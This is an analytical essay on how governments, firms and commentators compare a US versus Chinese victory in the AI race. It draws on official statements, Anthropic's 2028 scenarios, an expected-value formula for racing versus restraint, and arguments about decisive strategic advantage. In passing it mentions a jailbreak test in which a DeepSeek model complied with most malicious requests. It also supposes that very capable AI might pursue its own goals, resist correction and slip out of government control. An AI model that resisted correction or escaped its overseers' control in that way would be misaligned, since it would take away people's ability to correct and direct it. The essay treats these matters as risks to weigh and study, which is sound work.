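# Wanting One Side to Win: How Adversary Victory and Domestic Victory Are Compared in Great-Power Technology Competition

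## What it means to want one side to win

Adversary-win thinking is a way of deciding what to do about a powerful technology. A government, company or commentator compares the world after a rival state has gained a commanding lead (adversary victory) with the world after their own side has gained one (domestic victory), then picks the policy that makes the better outcome more likely. "Domestic" refers to the side doing the reasoning. The name "adversary-win thinking" is a descriptive label, since scholars have no settled term for the habit. People reason this way about transformative technologies, those that change economic and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. Today the subject is usually artificial intelligence, and the sides are usually the United States and China.

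US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Washington on 8 September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China were to pull away on AI, and that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. Bloomberg's reporters, in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, took him to be answering Americans upset about data centres going up near their homes. He also ruled out a slowdown, saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

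Five days later President Trump used the same reasoning to argue against a proposal from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had agreed with him. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote Trump as replying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but did not name any.

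Two official documents make the case at more length. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to human-level AI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a national-priority rating for the supplies they need. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, though the commission only advises Congress. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win, as the United States won the space race.

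Company heads, who have a commercial stake in the conclusion, have argued similarly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building such AI before authoritarian ones do. OpenAI has also opposed some regulation, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, because it said they would hurt American prospects against China.

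Chinese commentators make the same argument from the other side. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He said this is why China pushes for AI leadership of its own, a remark NDTV Profit also reported. After Amodei's appeal, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposed slowdown an attempt to uphold American "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. Neither Gao nor the newspaper sets Chinese policy, so their words are weaker evidence of official thinking than the American statements.

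### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, while superintelligence far exceeds them. Writers often blur the two. The Commission, for example, defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

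Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum roughly define an AI system as aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend, so an aligned system can still serve bad intentions. The worry about misalignment is that a very capable system might pursue its own goals and resist correction.

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run large models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. The US government has used them to restrict China's access to advanced chips, mainly those made by the American company Nvidia (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). According to reports in May 2026, however, the government had cleared sales of one Nvidia chip, the H200, to several Chinese firms.

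In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Gaining such an advantage is the most demanding sense of winning at AI.

### Preference, prediction and policy

Trump's answer in Ireland combined three claims. He wants the United States to stay ahead, which is a preference about who should win if one side must. He also predicts that somebody will win and that winning at AI will settle the rest. His policy conclusion is that the government should not hold the industry back. The prediction does not follow from the preference, and even together they do not imply the policy.

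A schoolteacher in Ohio might strongly prefer a world under American leadership to one under Chinese leadership. But she might also expect neither country to gain a permanent lead, because engineers in each copy the other's advances, and think that hurried development would cause accidents that hurt both. So she votes for a candidate who promises compulsory safety tests. She holds the preference as firmly as Bessent does, and she can reject his forecast and his advice without contradicting herself.

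Many people who write about AI professionally want one side to lead but don't think this justifies racing. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue that an American lead is "worth having" but no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry, so regulators should weigh costs and benefits as they do for medicines or cars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and that a rival who had it would be a grave threat, but they still reject racing. Amodei is harder to place, since he wants democracies to get there first and also wants the industry to slow down. Alberto suggests these aims may be compatible because he thinks American companies are far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead. If so, the case for Amodei's policy depends on a forecast of the size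 of that lead, and someone who shares his preference but expects a smaller lead could reasonably oppose the policy.

An episode from May 2026 shows what officials overlook when they treat the three claims as one. Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before the signing ceremony, saying, in Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), that "we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. Two weeks later he signed a slimmer version. As analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe it, the order created a voluntary programme under which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before their release, rather than the ninety days in the earlier draft. Supporters of both versions could want an American lead equally badly. They needed to settle whether another sixty days of voluntary testing would reduce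 that lead, and by how much, which Trump's remark did not estimate.

### Who "we" and "they" are

Speakers disagree about whose victory they want, often without noticing. Bessent talks about China, a state. The Commission writes mostly about a government, that of the Chinese Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping. Altman and Amodei contrast democratic countries with authoritarian ones. In a 2024 forecast quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the survival of "the free world" at stake. Senator Jim Banks calls the contest "a moral race", and Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*.

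A state, a government, a political system and a set of values can win or lose separately. The Action Plan calls for leading open AI models "founded on American values". It also directs a federal standards agency to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Officials of the previous administration would have listed different American values, and Trump revoked their main order on AI on his first day back in office. An American who wants "us" to win has to decide whether that means the country under any government or only under some.

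Companies also make it harder to say what counts as a win for one side. Private firms build the leading American systems, and in September 2026 the heads of several of them publicly disagreed with the president about how fast to go. US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting material on a huge scale from American models, potentially "with Chinese government awareness", The Straits Times reported. That wording leaves open whether, and in what sense, a success for DeepSeek is a success for the Chinese state.

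Mast likened AI to the spider that gave Peter Parker his powers, and said that whether it produces a hero or a villain "depends on the actions that are taken". This seems inconsistent with his labels, because it implies that a country becomes a hero or a villain through what it does with the power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that racing is morally right because that nation's victory would be better for the world. A victory that made Americans safer and everyone else poorer would support the national claim but refute the moral one. The moral claim is the one that matters to people in countries on neither side, such as Brazil or India, and it needs stronger evidence.

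### What counts as winning

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* contains at least four ideas of victory. The first is being first, which its comparison with the space race suggests. Arbel and Tokson object that the Moon landing gave that race an end, while AI development has none. The second is quality. The plan says that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and a country can have the best models without having reached any particular milestone first. The third is adoption. The plan's online summary traces economic growth to the uses of technology and calls for spreading American systems, hardware and standards throughout the world. The fourth is permanence. The plan opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

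One country can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. Bloomberg's report on Bessent mentions American worries about Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download), which are nearly as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much. A country could keep the best model and lose most of the world's users to a cheaper one. The Action Plan notes that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and calls for those models to be American.

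China appears to measure success differently, though the sources describing its measures have an interest in how they are presented. Gao contrasts China's open-source approach with what he calls American closed-source strategies, and claims that China leads but that no one dominates. The Commission, whose members are deeply suspicious of Chinese policy, describes a strategy of seeking self-sufficiency and global dominance in key sectors, including chips, batteries, robotics and AI, while making other countries more dependent on Chinese goods. The two accounts conflict over whether China seeks dominance. Yet on either account, Chinese officials could consider themselves successful with models somewhat behind the American frontier, provided the models were cheap, widely used, and able to run on chips that no foreign government could cut off.

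Lasting dominance, unlike the other meanings of winning, would give the race a finishing point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs one, and that nobody speaks of a race for GDP. If no country gains a decisive strategic advantage, the one that comes second can catch up or join with others to resist the leader, so losing is far less frightening. Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" is plausible only if winning means lasting dominance. The evidence people usually cite about who is ahead, such as test scores, market share and chip sales, concerns the lesser meanings.

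### From preference to racing

Racing means speeding up development, and accepting extra risk, to be ahead of the rival. Restraint means developing more slowly than one could, whether or not the rival does the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The table gives the payoffs to one side, and only their order matters.

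| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Own side races** | 4 | 2 |

Racing brings a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so racing is the better choice either way. Because the rival faces the same payoffs, both sides race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Different rankings lead to different advice. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory but doesn't want America to dominate everybody else would rank mutual restraint above winning alone, which swaps the 3 and the 4. For that person, racing makes sense only if the rival races too, so the decision depends on whether Bessent is right that China won't pause. Someone else may think that a two-sided race would probably end in disaster for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI systems. If that person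 ranks a two-sided race below even the rival's winning alone, the best response to a racing rival is to hold back.

Granting that AI of this power is feasible reasonably soon, the step from "better ours" to "so we should race" depends on six premises.

1. A lead brings lasting power. If followers catch up within months, the winner has gained some months.
2. The rival will otherwise get it. Restraint at home hands over the prize only if somebody on the other side is both willing and able to take it.
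3. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own. A small difference would not justify large risks.
4. One's own victory would be good. An outcome can be better than the rival's victory and still be bad.
5. Racing adds little danger, or at least less than it removes. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, asserted the weaker version when he said, in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".
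6. No third outcome is available, such as an agreement between the rivals or a lasting spread of power among many states. In November 2026 Bessent himself described a dialogue with the Chinese government on testing advanced models and reporting serious incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it involves no commitment to slow down.

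## How the two outcomes are compared

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is an unusually complete example of adversary-win thinking. It describes two versions of the world in 2028, one with the United States far ahead of China in AI and one with the two countries close together. It then lists the policies that Anthropic thinks would bring about the first. Anthropic chose 2028 because it expects transformative AI to have arrived by then.

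Much of Anthropic's worry about a Chinese lead concerns repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove that need. It cites the facial recognition and biometric surveillance that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang. It also expects armed forces to field new AI capabilities within weeks. Its example is its own Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

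### Anthropic's two scenarios

The argument starts from chips because Washington can restrict access to them but can do little about Chinese talent or electricity. Anthropic grants that Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data to compete, but says they lack compute. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

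Chinese labs have so few chips that they ought to be further behind than they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute, roughly what America has, with a lead of one to two years. Anthropic estimates the actual lead at "at least several months" and attributes the difference to evasion. Chinese labs smuggle in chips, and they rent computing power in South-East Asian data centres because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. They also open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped all this.

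Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about which country builds the most capable models, and domestic adoption is about which makes the best use of them in its own economy and government. Global distribution is about whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. Resilience, which Anthropic mostly leaves aside, is about which country stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks intelligence highest but allows that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by using and selling them more widely.

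In scenario one, American officials have acted. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China won't have the abilities American firms release that year until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The American advantage deters aggression and attracts allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that writes the rules. It also gives the United States leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

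In scenario two, officials have left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are "only a few months behind US models". China has adopted them faster across its economy and armed forces, which shifts the balance of power in its favour. Its military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the developing world on older chips and cheap, second-tier models, and the Chinese government gains influence over those markets.

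Anthropic uses the contrast to argue for three policies. It wants tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and foreign data centres, with more money for enforcement. It also wants action against distillation, including a law that makes clear it is illegal, and government promotion of American AI exports. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would profit from all three. Still, the policies would widen the American lead mainly by slowing China, and none would require American developers to hurry or accept extra risk, so they are not racing in the strict sense.

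### Near-parity counted as defeat

The blog post that introduces the paper warns of Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America". In scenario two, however, nobody overtakes America. The Chinese models are a few months behind, which is about where Anthropic puts them today, so the company's bad future closely resembles the present on the front it considers most important.

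Anthropic's case for treating this as defeat depends on the other fronts. In an earlier essay, quoted in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Amodei argued that even with equal AI, China could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses, and that it has the larger industrial base. If he is right, China would soon become more powerful than the United States even if their models were equal. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, replies that China has historically been slow to spread new technology through its economy. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. Cloud computing is only an analogy, and a determined government campaign might do better with AI. But Anthropic assumes in scenario two that the campaign has worked, without giving a reason to expect it.

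The company is more careful than most American officials about what winning means. It writes that calling the competition a race can give the false impression of "a finish line", and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. If the contest continues, it is harder to say what a lead of a year or two is for. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks advocates of racing "Then what?", since a country that reaches AGI first may gain little if it then stands by while its rival catches up.

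In May, Anthropic said that the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, and that it sustains itself as allies gather around the leader. Amodei made a different argument in September. According to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, he argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. On this view, the lead is a safety buffer that its holder uses to slow down and test. In scenario one, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and nobody has used any of it to slow down.

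Neither scenario includes people losing control of an AI system or the two governments signing a binding agreement. Yet Anthropic takes the possibility of agreement seriously. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and thinks they have the best prospects when America holds a large advantage. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company had urged Washington to take tougher measures when it should have been advocating dialogue. A month after Anthropic's paper came out, the company was pressing its rivals to pursue a form of AI arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026).

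The paper does consider danger in one important place, where Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would weaken safety. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If so, a larger lead makes catastrophe less likely, and Americans don't have to choose between their lead and their safety.

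Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns the safety practices of Chinese labs. The company reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites an American government test in which one DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs take less care, which is a reason to prefer that they not lead, but they don't show that American labs take less care when Chinese labs are close behind. Ding, in ChinAI, is not convinced that a large American lead is necessarily safer, and cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the effect of adding competitors depends on the circumstances.

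### The comparison as a decision

A government can only choose a policy, and each policy brings some chance of several outcomes, including disasters. Philosophers compared nuclear policies this way during the Cold War. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) considered whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons and defend itself by other means. He expected this to make nuclear war less likely and Soviet domination more likely. He observed that the worse nuclear war is compared with Soviet domination, the more extra risk of domination people should accept for a given cut in the risk of war.

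The same reasoning can be applied to AI with three outcomes: domestic victory, adversary victory and catastrophe. Domestic victory has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, a convention that only fixes the ends of the scale. Each person has to supply the value of adversary victory, *v*. Someone who sets *v* at 0.7 thinks certain adversary victory is exactly as good as a 70% chance of domestic victory and a 30% chance of catastrophe.

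Now suppose that racing, compared with restraint, raises the chance of domestic victory by *a* and the chance of catastrophe by *b*. The three chances have to add up to 100%, so racing must lower the chance of adversary victory by *a* + *b*. In other words, racing takes some futures in which the rival would have won, each worth *v*, and turns part of them into domestic victories and the rest into catastrophes. The change in expected value is:

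(*a* × 1) + (*b* × 0) − (*a* + *b*) × *v* = *a* − (*a* + *b*)*v*

Racing is better when this is greater than zero, which means when:

*v* < *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The fraction on the right is the share of prevented rival victories that become domestic victories instead of catastrophes. If that share is three quarters, people should race only if they value the rival's victory at less than 0.75.

The figures in this example are purely illustrative.

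| Outcome | Value | Chance with racing | Chance with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic victory | 1 | 60% | 35% |
| Adversary victory | *v* | 15% | 55% |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 25% | 10% |

Here *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.15, so the break-even value of *v* is 0.25 / 0.40, or 0.625. Two advisers can accept every number in the table and still recommend different policies. One thinks the rival's victory would be dreadful and sets *v* at 0.2. For her, racing scores 0.60 + (0.15 × 0.2) = 0.63 and restraint scores 0.35 + (0.55 × 0.2) = 0.46, so she recommends racing. The other thinks it would be bad but tolerable and sets *v* at 0.7. For him, racing scores 0.705 and restraint 0.735, so he recommends restraint. They disagree only about how bad it would be to lose, so debating chips and timelines would not reveal their disagreement.

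McMahan's point about trading one risk for another follows from the same arithmetic. In the table, restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points and raises the chance of adversary victory by 40, or about 2.7 points for each point of catastrophe removed. A person should accept at most 1 / (1 − *v*) points for each point removed, which is 1.25 for the first adviser and 3.3 for the second. McMahan thought that nuclear disarmament was a much better trade, because it would raise the chance of Soviet domination by not significantly more than it lowered the chance of war. He conceded that his argument would be weaker if nuclear war were already very unlikely, since disarmament could then do little to reduce the risk.

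### What the formula shows

Someone who thinks the rival's victory would be no better than catastrophe sets *v* at zero or below. The condition for racing then holds whenever *a* is positive, however large *b* is. Suppose racing would raise the chance of domestic victory from 35% to 36%, raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 60%, and lower the rival's chance of winning from 55% to 4%. A person with *v* at zero should still race, because domestic victory becomes one percentage point more likely. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away comes close to this valuation if taken literally.

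Few people would take that bet, and anyone who refuses it must think the rival's victory at least somewhat better than catastrophe. The bet breaks even at a *v* of only about 0.02, so even *v* = 0.05 makes it a bad one. Once the rival's victory is rated above catastrophe, the size of the added risk matters, and an advocate of racing has to estimate it.

At the other extreme, racing adds no risk of catastrophe, so *b* is zero, the break-even value is 1, and anyone who even slightly prefers domestic victory should support racing. Anthropic's comparison fits this case because neither of its scenarios includes a catastrophe. If a close race weakens safety, *b* is negative and the case for racing is stronger. The assumption that racing adds no risk is easier to defend for export controls, which slow the rival, than for the crash programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission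 recommended.

A belief about the rival can also make *b* zero. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, the other gets roughly nothing, and a failure ruins both equally. In a much simplified version, let *p* be the chance of ruin, *D* the harm that ruin does to each side and *V* the prize. The side that deploys first expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, and the other expects −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which doesn't depend on *D*. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe wouldn't deter either side and would only widen the range of conditions under which they deploy despite a negative expected result.

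*D* cancels out only if the rival would otherwise run the same risk. If the rival would wait or take more care, deploying first adds danger and *D* counts again. Officials who are sure that the rival will bring the danger about anyway can therefore dismiss it even if they think it is enormous.

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar comparison with numbers. It scores extinction as 0 and AI built by an international consortium under no time pressure as 1. If humanity survives, an American win after a race averages 0.95 and a Chinese win 0.8, or 0.85 if the United States doesn't race. The writer doesn't think it matters enormously who wins. To the writer's surprise, racing still scores better than not racing, but trying for the consortium beats both if it has about a 20% chance of success.

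The result depends on the assumptions about risk. In the essay, the chance of extinction averages 10% if America wins a race, 20% if China wins one, and 15% if China builds the technology alone. America wins slightly more than half the time, so the overall risk is about 15% with or without a race, and *b* is close to zero. One commenter objected, "You assume the conclusion", because the writer had assumed that developers' effort has little effect on safety. The objection matters because adding five percentage points to each of the two racing risks would make standing aside the better choice.

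### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats victory as all or nothing. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes weaker American wins: the United States might become strong enough to win a war with China, but only with heavy losses, or it might gain a better bargaining position without being able to dictate terms. Comparing a modest American lead with total Chinese domination overstates the value of coming first, so people who compare the outcomes need to hold the size of the win constant.

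In many possible futures, neither side wins. Suppose 40 of the 55 points under "adversary victory" in the restraint column actually represent rough parity, in which neither state can dominate the other, and that racing leaves no chance of parity.

| Outcome | Chance with racing | Chance with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic victory | 60% | 35% |
| Rough parity | 0% | 40% |
| Adversary victory | 15% | 15% |
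| Catastrophe | 25% | 10% |

The rival now has the same 15% chance of winning either way, so *v* makes no difference to the choice. Racing raises the chance of domestic victory by 25 points and lowers the chance of parity by 40 points, so it is better only if parity is worth less than 0.625. A person could loathe Chinese domination, value parity at 0.8, and choose restraint. Anthropic's second scenario is much closer to parity than to domination. To justify its policies by that scenario, the company has to show that near-parity is bad, which it can't do by describing a world under Chinese control.

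The formula also treats the probabilities as fixed, but the rival can respond to what the other side does. Advocates of racing usually count the rival's response to restraint. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, which is a reason to assign a high probability to adversary victory under restraint. But the rival may also respond to racing. Mateusz warns that a project that looks like a good bet in isolation can be a bad one after others have reacted to it. China might start its own crash programme or try to stop the American one by force. Ding argues that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, a downside that he thinks may be worth accepting but that Anthropic should acknowledge.

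Responses like these can reverse the recommendation. If China reacts to an American race by speeding up, racing might give the United States a 50% chance of victory instead of 60%, China 20% instead of 15%, and catastrophe 30% instead of 25%. The break-even value would then fall from 0.625 to about 0.43. An adviser who sets *v* at 0.5 would have recommended racing on the original figures but should now recommend restraint, though her opinion of China hasn't changed. Her counterpart in Beijing can do the same calculation with the countries swapped. If each adviser assumes the other country won't speed up, and both governments follow the advice to race, neither will get the odds its adviser calculated.

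## Whether a technical lead becomes lasting power

Getting and staying ahead in AI models is only the first of four steps the United States or China would have to take to rule the other. Second, the leader would have to turn its models into better weapons, better cyber operations and faster-growing industry. Third, it would have to be able to use these to make its rival give way on matters the rival would normally fight over. Fourth, it would have to make its position permanent, so that the rival couldn't recover. A country that had taken all four steps would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate the world.

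This is a demanding standard, as the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power may have to be safe from every counter-attack, including attacks with future weapons. For example, Russia can already destroy the United States but does not dominate it.

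*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls belief in the whole chain the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect advanced AI to produce new weapons of mass destruction, huge drone swarms, much better missile defences, and cyberattacks that could stop an enemy from retaliating. They think the leader could then use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme and never face a competitor again. Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, thinks the leader could destroy a rival's forces "without taking significant casualties".

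In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei expects that if AI keeps improving as it has for another year or two, a data centre will hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses. A government with 100 million of them could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He writes that if such a country faced one three years behind, it could be like "World War II Marines facing an army of medieval swordsmen".

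The comparison equates three years of AI progress with about five centuries of military progress, and Amodei doesn't say how he arrived at that rate. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, since the swordsmen couldn't destroy the Marines' home cities after losing the battle. But he could still have a point even if his rate is far off. If three years of AI progress were worth only thirty years of military progress, the match would resemble an army of 1991 fighting one of 1961, and the later army would win most of the battles.

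### How a small lead could grow

People still direct AI research, although Amodei says models now write most of the code at major AI companies. If AI systems came to do nearly all the research, the pace of progress would depend on how good those systems were. The country with the best systems would progress fastest, and each improvement would speed up the next. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine conclude that a country with even a small lead at that point could never be caught.

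Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both follow the same path. The first big improvement takes twelve months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because better AI is doing the work. The American developer finishes its first four improvements in months 12, 18, 21 and 22.5. The Chinese developer finishes its first in month 18 and its second in month 24. In month 23, the American developer has made four improvements and the Chinese developer has made one.

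The lead is still six months, but far more progress now happens in six months. The figures are invented and the halving couldn't go on for long, but the example shows why people who expect such feedback care about leads of a few months. A less familiar implication is that the follower reaches the same point half a year later unless the leader uses those six months to stop it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the feedback will be so strong. They cite work by Brundage and Werner, who find diminishing returns to extra computing power and data. Such diminishing returns would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. More efficient algorithms might avoid this problem, since each could help AI systems find the next, but finding them may get harder too.

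Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether being slightly ahead is enough, as advocates of racing seem to assume when they imagine a level of AI that defeats every level below it. Level 30 might dominate level 15, while level 16 would have only a modest edge over it. In that case the leader needs a large gap, which probably requires the explosive feedback that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

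Explosive feedback would also give people less time to make sure they could control each new system, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage to use. So the speed that makes a huge gap more likely also makes Washington or Beijing less likely to control the leading systems.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014). He agreed that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. But without rapid change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

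### Copying and theft

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and spies can steal a model by copying its weights, or trained parameters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five within a few months.

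*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. That may be too strong, but even Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China has a clear path to being competitive unless the labs drastically improve their security.

A stolen model would not make China equal to the United States, because China would also need chips to run it. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. If the American share could run Amodei's 100 million geniuses, the Chinese share could run about 14 million equally capable ones. China would be far from helpless with that many, but the Americans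 would still do more research and would soon have a better model, which China would then have to steal too.

AI might also help the labs defend themselves, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede. For now, though, anyone who forecasts a long American lead has to assume either that the labs will have much better security than they do today or that China will consistently fail to exploit their weak security.

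### From models to armies and factories

Better software doesn't immediately produce the physical things armies need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has improved more slowly than language models, so a country with excellent drone designs might still wait years for the factories to build them.

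Kahl applies the same reasoning to the whole competition. He divides it into the best models, the computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, vehicles, factories and weapons. A lead in one of these doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" division, in which American firms have the best models and AI services, while Chinese firms sell slightly worse technology more cheaply around the world and get further with AI in machines and infrastructure. Neither country would win outright. Kahl wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on the dangers they share.

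Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical only of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that to come out ahead, America should build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use the technology. Otherwise, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

Kahl's forecast that China will do well at applying AI is hard to reconcile with Ding's evidence that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt new technology. But neither view, if right, makes domination more likely. If Kahl is right, China has strengths that offset the American lead in models. If Ding is right, a Chinese lead in models would take a long time to increase China's power.

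Amodei could reply that both men are describing ordinary technologies. People took decades to redesign factories around electric motors, but ten million artificial engineers might do that kind of redesigning themselves. Kahl's evidence that the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally at drafting text or writing routine code doesn't settle this, because nobody expects those tasks to give one country power over another. The disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become and how quickly.

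Cyber operations are the exception to the argument about factories, because a country can deploy a better hacking system as soon as it has one. They would also give the leader its best chance of making a short lead permanent, by sabotaging the rival's AI projects before they catch up.

### What the leader would do with a year

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern challenges advocates of racing on this point by imagining that America reaches AGI a year before China. The Chinese government realises its mistake, declares an emergency and starts a crash programme, helped by knowing that AGI is possible and by whatever it can steal. Gwern considers what America might do with millions of AGIs in those twelve months. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license the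 technology to Beijing, or just enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%.

The first two choices risk a major war, and the last two let China catch up. Gwern calls it unserious for advocates to reply that the AGIs will think of something better. Clever advisers won't help if the government isn't willing to carry out any plan that would work. He also asks who the "you" with the exit strategy is, since the company that builds AGI, the president who takes charge of it and the president elected two years later may all want different things.

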